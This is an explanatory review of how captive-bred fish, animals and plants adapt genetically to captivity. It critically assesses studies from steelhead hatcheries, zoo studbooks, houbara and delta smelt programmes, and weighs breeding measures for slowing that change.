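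After almost six months, the tank fish averaged roughly 120 to 125 mm long, and those with hatchery parents were about 5 mm longer than those with wild parents. But in the streams, families with wild parents had significantly more survivors. Between 5 and 36 of the 120 fry from each family survived there from May to October.

The stream results also suggest when in life the harm occurs. In earlier studies, hatchery fish had already fallen behind by the time their young left the river, so the loss did not arise at sea. Either the hatchery adults spawned less successfully or their young survived less well in the river. In this experiment, staff fertilised the eggs by hand, so the poorer survival in the streams must have come from the young.

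If the same inherited traits cause fast growth in tanks and poor survival in streams, families that grow fastest in tanks should survive worst in streams, even among families with the same kind of parents. Blouin and colleagues found a trend in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. A family whose tank fish were 10 mm longer had about three or four fewer survivors out of 120, with a wide margin of error. With about 40 families and so much variation in survival, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But because it did not establish one, the results are also consistent with unrelated changes in growth and in the ability to survive in a stream.

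The study also had no mixed crosses, so the mothers' upbringing could account for some of the differences. The researchers lost the records that linked each stream fish to its size and stream, so they could not check whether the young of hatchery fish grew more slowly in the streams.

A rough calculation shows how strong selection would have to be to cause the whole 5 mm difference in one generation. Family explained about a quarter of the variation in length among the tank fish. Differences between families of full siblings reflect half of the additive genetic variation, so the heritability of length was probably no more than about 0.5. By the breeder's equation, the hatchery fish that returned to breed would have been at least 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 mm longer than the average of their generation at the same age. That is almost one standard deviation, since the spread of the family averages suggests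 a standard deviation of roughly 11 mm among individual fish. A breeder would get the same result by keeping only the longest 45 per cent or so.

This is considerably stronger than the strong selection in Ford's model, where the differential starts at a little under 0.6 standard deviations, but it is possible because few smolts survive the ocean.

Blouin and colleagues also tried to weaken the selection by changing the food. Ordinary hatchery feed contains 18 to 20 per cent fat, far more than the insects that young steelhead eat in streams. Feed with about 12 per cent fat made the fish slightly smaller, but families varied in size as much as before, and the young of hatchery fish were still larger than the young of wild fish. The ability to use fatty food is therefore probably not the main trait under selection, at least within that range of fat content.

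### Crowding, disease and the timing of maturity

Many of the genes that differed in the Hood River experiment are involved in wound healing, immunity and metabolism. The 2016 paper links these differences to crowding. Hatchery fish often have worn fins and other injuries, steelhead become more aggressive at high density, and disease spreads more easily among crowded fish. The parents of the Hood River fry had lived in a rearing tank with at least about 90 fish per cubic metre.

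This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary crowding. The fry were also too young to have fought over food, so their gene activity shows at most an inherited readiness for injury and infection. The Siletz genes fall into even broader categories: growth, development, behaviour, immunity and metabolism. These cover so much of what a young fish does that they do little to identify which traits are selected.

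Age at maturity may be another target of selection. The best example among salmon is the Wenatchee Chinook, whose most successful parents had sons that matured young and small. *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning* raises a similar possibility for delta smelt, a small Californian fish. Smelt with more hatchery ancestry reproduced better in the hatchery, and the researchers suspected selection on age at maturity, because a fish that is not ready when staff pair the others may miss its chance to breed.

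### The dispute over egg size

In a river, a large egg gives a young fish a better start, but a female that lays larger eggs can lay fewer of them. Hatcheries keep most of the young from small eggs alive, so females with many small eggs should leave more offspring there. *Rapid Evolution of Egg Size in Captive Salmon* (Heath et al., 2003) reported that the eggs of captive Chinook salmon had become smaller within a few generations, and that eggs were also smaller in river populations that hatcheries had heavily supplemented.

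Fleming and three colleagues disputed the paper in *Science* the same year, and Fox and Heath published a reply. The trend is hard to interpret because egg size depends partly on the conditions a female grows up in. Fraser and colleagues found that brook trout females from three populations laid clearly larger eggs after growing up in tanks than wild females did. This change took one generation and was the opposite of the one in the Chinook. A trend in a hatchery's egg records could therefore come from better feeding, faster growth or a different age at spawning. To separate these effects from evolution, researchers would have to rear females of old and new stock side by side. Heath's mechanism is sound in theory, and it would also produce a heritable maternal effect, but the size of the evolutionary change remains doubtful.

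### Why populations differ

Salmon and trout may respond to captivity faster than most animals. The Siletz researchers suggest possible reasons, including their large number of eggs, their high genetic variation and a duplication of their whole genome about 100 million years ago, which left them with spare copies of many genes. They add that biologists are more likely to notice rapid change in salmon than in other animals because hatcheries are so numerous and release so many fish.

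Populations of the same species can also respond very differently to captivity. Fraser and colleagues studied nine brook trout populations that live within an area of about 15 by 10 kilometres at Cape Race, Newfoundland. Most have been isolated for thousands of years, in streams that end in waterfalls 30 to 50 metres high. In the same hatchery, with the same food and water, almost all the young of one population died within eight weeks of absorbing their yolk, while other populations survived well. Some populations did well at one stage and badly at another. For example, several from the eastern streams survived to maturity in good numbers, but more of their females then produced poor eggs.

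The less diverse populations, the kind conservationists often bring into captivity, tended to survive worst. Heterozygosity accounted for 44 to 57 per cent of the variation in survival between populations, depending on the type of genetic marker. The researchers suggest that it predicted survival better than the number of breeding adults did because it reflects a population's size over a much longer period, including past crashes that recent counts miss.

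In populations where captive male brook trout grew much faster than females, more males died around the breeding season. Males put more energy into reproduction than females do, and the researchers suspect that rapid growth in the tanks made reproduction even harder on them.

Heavy deaths in hatchery tanks create an opportunity for selection, because the survivors may not be a random sample, but the deaths alone are not evolution. In the less diverse populations, the surviving females tended to differ more from wild females in their number of eggs and in the share of body weight that went into them, though neither trend was statistically significant. The researchers did not release the fish, so they could not test how the survivors or their young would have done in the streams.

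## Does it happen in zoo and conservation breeding programmes?

Zoos often know more about their animals' ancestry than hatcheries do, but it is hard to tell from their records whether a population has evolved. Most zoo species have a single captive population, so researchers have nothing to compare it with, whereas the fly and mouse experiments ran several populations side by side. Zoo populations are also small, so chance differences between a few litters can look like a trend. A cheetah cub born in 2010 probably had more captive ancestors than one born in 1970, but it probably also had better veterinary care, and inbreeding tends to rise over the same period. A change in cub survival over the generations could therefore be due to chance, better care, inbreeding or adaptation to captivity.

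The steelhead researchers avoided such problems by crossing hatchery and natural-origin fish and rearing the young together. Programmes for highly threatened species can rarely spare animals for such experiments, so most of the evidence comes from breeding records.

### Offspring survival in fifteen species

Farquharson, Hogg and Grueber pooled studbooks for 11 placental mammals, the Tasmanian devil and three reptiles in *Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding*. The studbooks covered 58,611 animals, and they could use 37,484 of them. They received no bird studbooks, and they left out species that zoos manage as groups because too many parents were unknown.

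For each animal, they recorded whether it lived long enough to breed. They counted wild-born animals as generation 0 and captive-born animals as one more than the average of their parents' generations, so the cub of a wild-born father and a first-generation mother is in generation 1.5. The mothers' average generation was about 0.2 in the three reptiles and 4.2 in the European mink, the species with the most generations in captivity, where some mothers were in the tenth.

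The researchers then estimated the effects of seven variables together: each parent's generation, age and inbreeding, and the young animal's own inbreeding. They also allowed for species, region and year of birth. They can separate the effect of generation from that of birth year because wild animals keep arriving, so one cub may have wild-born parents while another born that year has captive great-grandparents. The main analysis used only one animal from each litter, 21,282 in all.

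Inbreeding had the clearest effect, and it was harmful in all 15 species. For a typical species in the model, raising a young animal's inbreeding by one standard deviation would reduce its chance of reaching breeding age from about 61 to 57 per cent.

On average, generations in captivity had no detectable effect on survival. Any average change in the odds of survival was unlikely to exceed about 6 per cent per standard deviation of either parent's generation. But the effect differed greatly between species.

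| Species | Young analysed | N<sub>e</sub> | Mother's generation, average (highest) | Offspring survival with more generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | 958 | 108 | 3.0 (6.1) | Rose |
| African wild dog | 5,391 | 81 | 2.2 (6.6) | Rose |
| Western swamp tortoise | 581 | 29 | 0.2 (1) | Rose |
| Black-and-white ruffed lemur | 3,516 | 276 | 2.4 (6.0) | Fell |
| Tasmanian devil | 1,111 | 163 | 1.3 (5.4) | Fell |

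The tortoise records included no parents beyond the first captive generation, so the analysis only compared wild-born parents with captive-born ones. The result is therefore not really a trend over generations.

The rising survival in the wolves and wild dogs is consistent with adaptation to captivity, but it could also have come from parents that grew up around people and were calmer with their pups, which needs no genetic change. Falling survival is harder to explain by adaptation. It could come from a build-up of harmful mutations, or from inbreeding that the studbooks miss because they treat all wild-caught founders as unrelated. If some of the founding devils were cousins, their descendants were more inbred than recorded, and the error would carry into later generations. However, the red wolf also passed through a severe bottleneck, and its survival rose.

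Closely related species responded differently, so a zoo cannot predict how one lemur species will fare from the record of another. The study is good evidence that offspring survival changes over generations even in well-managed programmes. But it cannot show how much of the change is genetic, and it did not measure survival in the wild.

The researchers repeated the analysis using only young with two captive-born parents. The fathers' results hardly changed, but the effect of the mother's generation became slightly negative in every species. This result is too weak to support Farquharson and colleagues' conclusion that females from the second captive generation onwards are likely to see slight declines in offspring survival. The average decline in the odds of survival was about 3 per cent, with a margin of error that included no change. The agreement between species is also weaker evidence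 than it looks, because this kind of model pulls each species' estimate towards the common average when the estimated differences between species are small.

An earlier study by the same three researchers, *A meta-analysis of birth-origin effects on reproduction in diverse captive environments* (2018), combined 115 comparisons from 39 papers on 44 species. Surprisingly, wild-born animals had 74 per cent higher odds of reproducing successfully in captivity than captive-born ones, the opposite of the pattern in first-generation hatchery steelhead. The estimate is uncertain, because its margin of error included no difference once the researchers allowed for how closely the species were related. Many of the papers also covered only the first captive generation, when an unnatural upbringing could easily outweigh any genetic gain.

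### Houbara bustards: more eggs with each generation

The houbara programme at Missour in Morocco has far more animals than most zoo programmes. It grew from 296 birds in 1996 to 7,768 in 2019. Staff house the birds singly and breed them by artificial insemination, so they know almost every bird's parents. *Reproductive performance in houbara bustard is affected by the combined effects*, by Rabier, Lesobre and Robert, draws on records of 7,242 females and 5,053 males, some with up to five generations of captive ancestry.

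They separated the effects of age, inbreeding and generations, which breeding records usually mix together. Houbara breed best at around 8 to 12 years old and then decline steeply, so a flock with many birds in their prime would look more fertile than an older one whatever its ancestry. The managers had kept inbreeding very low, with fewer than 1 per cent of the birds as inbred as the offspring of half-siblings, so it complicated the analysis much less than in most zoos. The few highly inbred males did have far fewer sperm.

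The main results for generations, after allowing for age and inbreeding, were:

- Females with about five generations of captive ancestry laid 98 per cent more eggs in a year than founders.
- Males with a similar history produced 33 per cent more sperm per ejaculate and displayed on 33 per cent more days.
- Hatching success and egg weight did not change detectably.

These figures compare the two ends of the range, and most birds were nearer the middle, at two or three generations. The extra eggs came from more clutches over a longer season, not from larger clutches. Wild houbara usually lay one clutch a year and replace it if they lose it, according to *Conservation and Captive Breeding of the Asian Houbara Bustard (Chlamydotis macqueenii)*, which covers a closely related species. Staff at Missour remove the eggs every day, which for the hen is much like losing a nest repeatedly, so hens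 that readily lay again will produce more eggs.

Rabier and colleagues say they cannot tell plasticity from adaptation. They suggest that a bird with plentiful food and no predators can put more into breeding. That would explain why captive birds lay more than wild ones, but it does not easily explain why fifth-generation birds lay more than founders, because many founders hatched from wild eggs that staff had collected and so also grew up in captivity. The cause seems to be something that accumulates across generations, whether genetic change, maternal effects or improvements in husbandry that the model did not fully remove. Husbandry is a less likely explanation than it would be in most zoos, because adding wild eggs has kept the flock's average at about 2.5 generations in captivity since 2008.

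The increase is also hard to explain by selection alone. Doubling in five generations means a gain of about 14 per cent per generation, or one egg on the flock's average of seven. Even if the heritability of egg number were 0.5, which is generous, the breeder's equation would require a selection differential of two eggs. Males lay no eggs, so if selection acted only through the mothers, those that bred would have to lay about four eggs more than average, which is implausible in a programme that tries to equalise family sizes. Selection on sperm is more plausible, because males with plenty of good sperm are more useful for insemination. The increase in eggs probably has several causes, and it is impossible to tell from the records how much each contributed.

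### Delta smelt: losing the ability to catch up

Delta smelt normally live for one or two years, so the hatchery population at the University of California, Davis, went through about ten generations in little more than a decade. Staff use DNA to identify each fish's parents, so they know how many generations of its ancestors lived in the hatchery. They also add wild fish every year, avoid pairing relatives and equalise family sizes. Despite these precautions, parents with the most hatchery ancestry had 81 per cent more surviving offspring in the hatchery than those with the least.

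In *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning*, LaCava, Griffiths and colleagues tested whether selection on the timing of maturity caused this advantage. They expected hatchery fish to mature earlier, but the typical age at maturity rose by 2.2 weeks between 2010 and 2021. Neither the parents' age at maturity nor the week in which they matured affected how many offspring they had, so timing apparently did not cause the hatchery fish's advantage.

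Fish that hatch late in the season mature faster, which lets them spawn at about the same time as the rest. This plasticity was weaker in fish with more hatchery ancestry. According to the fitted model, a fish one generation from the wild that was born 60 days late would make up about 52 of those days, while a fish with eight generations in the hatchery would make up about 31.

LaCava and colleagues attribute this to relaxed selection. In the wild, a fish that matures after the others have spawned may find no mate. The hatchery spawns roughly the same number of fish each week for about three and a half months, so a fish that is born late and matures slowly can still spawn. The heritability of age at maturity was only about 0.15, but the ability to adjust that age can have a separate genetic basis. Plasticity often lets an animal cope with a new place without evolving, so losing it could matter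 more after release than a two-week delay.

The evidence that the loss is genetic is moderately good. All the fish lived in the same hatchery, and the comparison left out those born so late that staff had kept them at different temperatures. But fish with seven or more generations of hatchery ancestry did not exist before 2016, and by then few fish had only one or two. Any change in hatchery practice over the decade could therefore look like an effect of ancestry, and the same problem affects the 81 per cent advantage in offspring. Staff also stopped checking for mature fish once they had enough pairs, so the records miss some fish that matured late.

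### Wild boar: a mark of captivity with no evolution

The bones of captive animals often differ from those of wild ones, and a museum skeleton rarely shows whether the difference was inherited. Ocaña, Cucchi and colleagues (2026), in *Morphofunctional effects of captivity on the microanatomy of the talus bone*, studied a case where the answer is mostly known. Researchers took six-month-old wild boar from a single, genetically uniform population and kept them until about the age of two, some in a 100-square-metre stall and others in a 3,000-square-metre pen. The team compared scans of an ankle bone, the talus, from 21 of these animals and 20 free-living boar.

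The captive boar had a thinner outer layer of bone at its thickest point, relative to the bone's size, than five free-living boar from the same population. The captive animals had not been bred in captivity over generations, so the difference, which Ocaña and colleagues call plastic, probably arose during their lives.

The spongy bone inside was also denser in the captive boar, the opposite of what the researchers expected in animals that walked less. On average, bone filled about 80 per cent of this inner region in the captive animals, 73 per cent in the five free-living boar from the same population and 68 per cent in 15 boar that hunters had killed in two other forests. The captive boar differed statistically significantly only from the hunted boar, which came from other populations and may have differed genetically, so even this experiment does not fully separate the effects of upbringing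 and ancestry. The researchers suggest that repetitive pacing or sudden charges at the fence might have loaded the ankle more heavily, but they did not measure either.

The best of four computer classifiers correctly sorted 12 of 13 bones it had not trained on into captive and free-living animals. That figure slightly overstates its accuracy, because the team chose the classifier that did best on that test. Still, a trait can distinguish captive from wild animals fairly reliably without any evolution. Ocaña and colleagues hope archaeologists will use the ankle bone to detect early domestication. The bone may well show that people penned an animal, but it would not show that the herd had begun to change genetically.

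It is therefore hard to say how often changes in captive animals are inherited and how often they are plastic. Ocaña and colleagues, citing the most relevant review, *The phenotypic costs of captivity* (Crates, Stojanovic and Heinsohn, 2023), explain that the two remain difficult to tell apart because for most species nobody has mapped which genes affect which traits. Counting the reported changes would not answer the question either, because many of the studies compared animals that had grown up in different places.

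### Pocket mice and their gut bacteria

The number of generations in captivity is an imperfect measure of genetic change because parents pass on more than genes. Young mammals also get gut bacteria from their mothers and surroundings, and these bacteria affect digestion, immunity and possibly reproduction.

The Pacific pocket mouse, an endangered Californian species, has had a breeding programme since 2012. Williams, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Captivity drives multi-generational shifts in the gut microbiome*, identified the bacteria in droppings from wild-caught founders and four generations of their descendants. The mix changed within the founders' first year in captivity and kept changing until the third captive-born generation, then settled. The total diversity of bacteria stayed much the same, but other types from the same bacterial families replaced many of those common in wild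 mice.

The mice changed on a similar schedule. Founders became heavier in captivity than wild mice, but by about the third generation their descendants' weights had moved back towards the wild average. Male breeding condition also returned towards the wild level. Females seemed to come into breeding condition more often in later generations, but that trend was not quite statistically significant.

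This change may be at least partly genetic adaptation to captivity. Few mice founded the colony and few bred in the early generations, so selection could have been strong. But the change could also come from a gut community adjusting to a diet rich in millet and sunflower seeds, from calmer mothers, or from keepers learning their job. Records of generations and breeding condition alone can't distinguish these explanations. For this reason, Kwon and Jeong (2026) warn in *Fecal Microbiomes in Ex Situ-Managed Mammals* that differences in generation number can mislead comparisons between breeding centres or between groups of released animals.

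The evidence that bacteria are the cause is weak too. Williams and colleagues found several types associated with successful breeding in a mouse's first season, but the abundance of those types did not change significantly over the generations. If they stayed about as common, they can hardly explain a trend across generations. A better test would be to give founders the bacteria of later generations and see whether they breed sooner.

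### Plants in botanic gardens and seed banks

Researchers can compare cultivated plants with the original wild stock, a comparison that zoos cannot make with animals. They can freeze part of a wild collection in a seed bank, grow the rest in a botanic garden for many generations, and then sow both in the same bed.

Cultivated plants are likely to lose seed dormancy. Dormant seeds do not germinate the first time conditions are suitable, so in the wild, seeds still in the soil can replace a year's seedlings that die in a drought. But a gardener who sows a tray in spring, plants out whatever comes up and throws the rest away is discarding the dormant seeds. Farmers have done much the same for thousands of years, and many crops have little dormancy left.

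The change could be very fast. Suppose a self-fertilising annual has two inherited types in equal numbers, and 90 per cent of one type's seeds germinate in the first spring but only 30 per cent of the other's do. If all the seedlings do equally well and the gardener collects seed from all of them, the faster-germinating type makes up 75 per cent of the plants after one sowing, 90 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. Real populations should usually change more slowly, because many genes affect dormancy and cross-pollination mixes them.

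Dormancy also depends on growing conditions while the seeds ripen on the mother plant. Garden seeds might therefore germinate more readily than wild ones just because their mothers had a warm summer or regular watering. To rule this out, researchers need to grow both stocks in the same garden for a generation and then test the seeds those plants produce.

Plants in seed banks undergo the same selection less often. Seed banks have to regrow a stock when too few of its seeds still germinate, and each regrowth is a generation in cultivation. An annual that a garden resows every year goes through 100 generations in a century, while a frozen stock that needs regrowing every 25 years goes through four. Storage can also cause selection, because the seeds that survive it may differ genetically from those that die.

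## How can breeders slow the change, and what does that cost?

Few animal programmes can freeze their stock as seed banks do, but breeders can try to reduce any of the terms in Frankham's formula: the number of generations, the strength of selection, the heritable variation and N<sub>e</sub>. They can also bring in wild animals. Frankham and Loebel proposed equalising family sizes, lengthening generations and bringing in wild genes in 1992.

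### Fewer generations

Breeders can slow the change most directly by releasing animals sooner. Williams and Hoffman consider this the best measure, although they found only three studies that tested it directly, on oldfield mice, midwife toads and large white butterflies, and none of these measured survival after release. In a fourth study, Earnhardt simulated releases from the pedigrees of the sunbittern, the maned wolf and the Mexican wolf. The released group carried the largest share of the founders' diversity when it consisted of the animals with the fewest captive generations, but the simulation did not estimate how many would survive. Releasing those animals also removes them from the captive group, which needs their diversity too.

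Early release only makes sense once the original threat has gone. Until then, a programme can lengthen the generations by letting its animals breed later. Suppose a species breeds at an average age of five and the programme, with an N<sub>e</sub> of 50, has to last a century. That is 20 generations, and Frankham's sum gives a total change of 18.2 times the first generation's response. Postponing breeding to an average age of eight reduces this to 12.5 generations and a total of 11.8. The population also keeps 88 per cent of its diversity instead of 82 per cent.

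Williams and Hoffman describe the effect of the number of generations as exponential, but in the formula it is at most proportional. Here, 37.5 per cent fewer generations give 35 per cent less adaptation. They still seem right to prefer later breeding, because it reduces adaptation, drift and inbreeding together.

Keepers can postpone breeding by separating males from females, but this takes space, and in some social species it leads to stress and fighting. The alternative is contraception. An American zoo database held records of its use in 261 species and more than 4,800 animals. Williams and Hoffman found 31 published studies covering 55 kinds of mammal, and the side effects varied a great deal:

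- Hoofed animals mostly tolerated the two commonest non-steroidal methods well.
- Cats and other carnivores on steroid hormones had more disease of the reproductive organs, and lions with implants lost secondary sexual characteristics.
- Tigers were less likely to breed after keepers removed their implants than tigers that had never had one.
- Golden lion tamarins had many stillbirths and low infant survival.

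A genetically valuable animal has to be able to breed afterwards, and researchers had shown this in only 19 species. Delaying breeding can also do harm without any drug. Female white rhinoceroses and African elephants that go without calves for years develop disease of the reproductive tract and stop breeding earlier. Chimpanzees, mouse lemurs and some small monkeys may not develop normal social and sexual behaviour. Small cats are poor candidates because they live short lives, have small litters and lose fertility quickly. Late breeding probably also selects for animals that stay fertile longest, which the calculation above does not include.

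### Frozen sperm, eggs and cells

Frozen sperm lets a male father young long after his death. Suppose breeders use a wild-caught male's sperm to inseminate a female in the tenth captive generation. By the method that Farquharson and colleagues used for studbooks, the young would be in generation 6, rather than generation 11 if the father were also from the tenth generation. The sperm may also carry gene variants that the living population has lost.

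Williams and Hoffman found reports of frozen reproductive material from 241 species, nearly all of it sperm. Only two species, both primates, had frozen eggs, because small changes in an egg's structure can ruin it. Breeders can save a female's genes by freezing embryos instead, and five primate species and the ocelot had produced young that way. Each species needs its own freezing method, which is slow and expensive to develop. A female of the same species or a suitable domestic relative also has to carry the young. Frankham noted that these techniques were not available for most endangered species.

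Breeders of the black-footed ferret, a North American predator of prairie dogs, have gone furthest in using frozen sperm and cells. All the ferrets in the breeding programme descended from seven animals that biologists caught in Wyoming in the 1980s. Breeders have produced kits by insemination with sperm frozen for up to 20 years. They also had frozen cells from Willa, a wild-caught female who died in 1988 and had no living descendants. Elizabeth Ann, a clone of Willa, was born in December 2020 but never bred. Two more clones were born in 2023, and one, Antonia, had three kits in 2024, two of which survived.

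The cloning was meant to restore diversity, but Willa's genes had also not been through three decades of captive breeding. Two kits will make little difference unless their descendants become common in the programme. The clones carry domestic mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes that mothers pass on, because domestic ferrets supplied the eggs. Breeding from the clones' sons removes the domestic DNA.

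### Equal families and mean kinship

Breeders can also weaken selection by keeping the same number of young from every pair, so that selection acts only among siblings. Half of the heritable variation lies between families of full siblings, so in theory this should halve the rate of adaptation.

*Does equalization of family sizes reduce genetic adaptation to captivity?* tested this on fruit flies for 25 generations. The captive environment was uncrowded, with copper sulphate in the food. Populations with equal families came to produce 8.8 per cent more offspring per pair than the original stock, and populations with unequal families 17.5 per cent more, as theory predicted. Frankham and his co-authors then tested the flies in "wild" conditions, which were crowded and competitive, without copper. The populations with equal families had lost 38 per cent of their fitness and the others 43 per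 cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If the loss in the wild had been proportional to the gain in captivity, equal family sizes should have cut the loss to about 21 per cent. One likely reason they didn't is that much of the loss had nothing to do with adapting to captivity. The flies lived uncrowded for 25 generations, so relaxed selection could have eroded their ability to compete. Equal family sizes don't prevent that, and Lynch and O'Hely would expect them to make it worse. The difference was in the predicted direction, so the experiment may also have failed to detect a small benefit. But Frankham reports that two related methods, equalising founder representation and minimising kinship, also gave flies no higher fitness in the wild than random breeding, although both reduced inbreeding.

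Minimising kinship is the standard method in zoos. The kinship of two animals is the inbreeding coefficient their young would have, so it is 25 per cent for full siblings from unrelated, non-inbred parents. An animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with the whole captive population. If one founder has 30 living descendants and another has only one, the second founder's descendant has a low mean kinship and gets priority for breeding. Once the founders' lines are about equally common, the method amounts to keeping family sizes equal.

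Pairing by mean kinship has fewer drawbacks than equalising family sizes by culling, because many people object to killing healthy surplus young and a slow-breeding species has none to spare. But both methods raise N<sub>e</sub>, which makes the remaining selection more effective, and pairs chosen from a studbook may still refuse to breed. Sauve, Hudecki and colleagues, in *Improving species conservation plans under IUCN's One Plan Approach*, cite a houbara study that found evolutionary change in sperm and egg production, courtship display and body weight within five generations, despite breeding by mean kinship.

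### Three breeding rules in mice

Lacy and colleagues compared three breeding rules in their six populations of white-footed mice. They bred two populations at random, two by mean kinship and two for "docility", meaning the least back-flipping and bar-gnawing. They never paired close relatives under any of the rules, and each population had 20 breeding pairs per generation.

| Rule | N<sub>e</sub> | Highest inbreeding after 18 generations |
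|---|---|---|
| Random | 28 and 29 | 27% in both |
| Mean kinship | 37 and 44 | 23% and 20% |
| Docility (surviving population) | 24 | 30% |

Mean kinship slowed inbreeding, as intended, but did not stop the mice adapting. Under both random breeding and mean kinship, the share of pairs that produced a litter rose from less than half to more than 80 per cent by the ninth generation. Across all the populations, the average time from pairing to conception fell from about 17 days to seven within five generations. The share of pairs breeding rose, if anything, slightly faster under mean kinship. This makes sense if most of the selection was against pairs that failed to breed at all, because the rule can only balance families among pairs that have offspring.

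Willoughby, Ivy and colleagues (2017), in *Inbreeding and selection shape genomic diversity in captive populations*, then examined 5,454 sites in the mice's DNA where a single letter varies, using mice from four generations and from the wild source. For each site, they simulated 100 times how far chance alone would move its frequency under each breeding rule. They counted a site as under selection if its real frequency ended up closer to 0 or 1 than in almost all the simulations.

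The number of such sites rose over the generations but did not differ significantly between the three rules. With only one or two populations per rule, the test could have missed a moderate difference. By generation 19, the mean-kinship mice had kept more diversity at the selected sites, and Willoughby and colleagues conclude that the mean-kinship rule moderates adaptation to captivity.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers counted a site as selected if its allele frequency moved towards 0 or 1, which by definition reduces diversity, so their method partly accounts for the low diversity at those sites. They compared how much less diverse each mouse was at selected sites than at other sites. The gap was 0.252 under mean kinship, 0.264 under breeding for docility and 0.276 under random breeding. They call the difference between mean kinship and random breeding significant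 because the standard-error ranges do not overlap, but a conventional test on those figures would probably not find it significant. The mice never left the laboratory, so the study cannot show whether those bred by mean kinship would do better outdoors, as Willoughby and colleagues expect.

### Letting animals choose their mates

Breeding by pedigree removes mate choice, and losing it may do harm. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* (Chargé, Teplitsky and colleagues, 2014) reviews the case for restoring mate choice. If females prefer healthy males, males with many harmful mutations leave fewer young, which would counter relaxed selection.

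Several experiments support the idea:

- In 19 guppy populations kept for nine generations, offspring became smaller everywhere, but more so where the researchers forced the fish to be monogamous.
- Female house mice that could mate with males they preferred had more litters, and their young survived better.
- In very small populations of bulb mites (five males and five females), 49 per cent of the monogamous lines died out, against 27 per cent of the lines with competition for mates. In a similar experiment at high temperature, every monogamous line died out and none of the others did.

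Choice may also help a programme that uses artificial insemination. Houbara females that watched an attractive male display hatched more of their eggs after insemination, and their chicks grew faster. The displays did not change who fathered the chicks, so a programme could use them and still choose the pairs from the studbook.

The main objection to mate choice is that it makes family sizes unequal again. A few popular males father most of the young, N<sub>e</sub> falls, and selection between families returns at full strength. Captive females may also choose the males that cope best with the cage. Bright colour can show a female that a wild male finds food and resists disease, but it shows much less when every male has the same diet and veterinary care.

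Genes that benefit males can also harm females. In fruit fly populations already well adapted to their surroundings, sexually successful males sired less fit daughters. They sired fitter daughters when the experimenters kept adding badly adapted gene variants. The effect on daughters therefore seems to depend on how many harmful variants a population carries, which a zoo will rarely know. Chargé and colleagues advise caution, which seems right. The safest way to use mate choice is probably to offer a female a few males that all have acceptable mean kinship.

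### Wild-like housing

Making captivity more like the wild would select for wild traits, and it is the only measure that acts directly on the cause of adaptation. Frankham considers it largely impractical. Captive breeding works because keepers remove predators, limit disease and provide food, and zoos cannot give large animals natural ranges.

Zoos build more natural enclosures mainly for the animals' welfare. Williams and Hoffman found only two studies that looked for possible genetic effects. Among populations of the Socorro isopod, a small crustacean, those kept in surroundings most like the natural habitat diverged least from the original stock in both genes and body form. A red junglefowl population that people had handled for almost ten years was much less fearful than one kept for more than 40 years in more natural surroundings away from people. That difference may have been learned,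 and the two populations also had different genetic backgrounds.

Williams and Hoffman recommend keeping small species under natural light cycles and temperatures, but without predators or drought. This is affordable and could preserve traits such as the timing of breeding, but it would not preserve defences against predators.

### Small groups, crossed before release

Small populations adapt less to captivity, so a programme can also divide its animals into isolated groups and cross them shortly before release. Each group loses diversity, but different groups lose different variants by chance, so together they can keep more variants than a single large population does.

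The table compares maintaining an N<sub>e</sub> of 100 as one herd with maintaining it as four isolated groups of 25. It uses Frankham's formula, sets the first generation's response to 1 and assumes that the four groups start out unrelated.

| | One herd | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Inbreeding after 20 generations | 10% | 33% |
| Adaptation after 20 generations | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| Diversity kept overall after 20 generations | 90% | 92% |
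| Inbreeding after 50 generations | 22% | 64% |
| Adaptation after 50 generations | 44.3 | 31.8 |
| Diversity kept overall after 50 generations | 78% | 84% |

After 20 generations the groups have adapted only 13 per cent less than the herd, but are more than three times as inbred. If every ten points of inbreeding led to the loss of 5 per cent of the young, each group would be losing about 16 per cent, against 5 per cent in the herd. After 50 generations the losses would be 28 and 11 per cent. On these figures alone, dividing the herd looks like a poor choice for most zoo species, which will not reach 50 generations for centuries.

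Crossing the groups produces young that are hardly inbred, and each group's genes can mask harmful variants from the other, as in the fruit fly crosses that Frankham relies on.

Margan and colleagues tested the strategy in 1998 on fruit flies kept for 50 generations. They compared, for example, one population with an N<sub>e</sub> of 100 against two of 50 and four of 25. Before the test, they pooled the small populations and let them mate at random for eight to ten generations. According to Frankham, the pooled populations did better than the single large one under wild-like conditions in every comparison, and finer division usually gave better results. The advantage lasted at least eight generations after pooling, so it can't have been just the brief vigour of first-generation crosses. This is the best experimental support for any of the breeding measures in wild-like conditions, though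 it comes from laboratory flies.

There is less evidence from other animals. Williams and Hoffman found seven studies of divided captive populations. In a cichlid fish from Lake Victoria, the groups lost diversity over five generations, but together they had about as much as the founders.

The theory assumes that no group dies out. One of the two docile mouse populations did, though selection on behaviour was probably the main cause. Inbreeding can be less damaging than that. Huynh‐Dam, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Breeding Frequency Mitigates Inbreeding Depression in Peromyscus in Captivity*, analysed a colony of deer mice that has been closed since the early 1960s. More closely related parents lost more of their pups before weaning, though the link was weak. They also had litters more often, so they weaned no fewer pups. A released mouse with less food might not be able to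 make up for lost pups this way.

Breeders can limit inbreeding by moving animals between groups. The usual advice is to move one animal every one or two generations. In the standard model of many groups that exchange animals at random, one migrant per generation holds the extra inbreeding caused by dividing the population at about 20 per cent, whatever the size of the groups. This requires fewer transfers than managing all the animals as a single herd, which saves money and reduces injuries and the spread of disease. But a migrant from another zoo brings few wild variants if both zoos have been selecting for the same traits.

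### Adding wild animals

Regularly adding wild-caught parents limits the change. Suppose captivity shifts a trait by one unit per generation and a tenth of the parents in every generation are wild-caught. The wild parents cancel a tenth of the accumulated shift each generation, so it stops growing at about ten units. In a large closed population, the shift would reach about 50 units after 50 generations if it continued at the same rate.

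Captive populations can still adapt substantially when breeders add wild animals. The delta smelt hatchery added wild fish every year, but the parents with the most hatchery ancestry still had far more surviving young in the hatchery. Williams and Hoffman also describe a Chinook salmon hatchery that bred only from natural-origin fish. Its fish still became smaller and matured at different times, although the researchers could not separate genetic from environmental causes.

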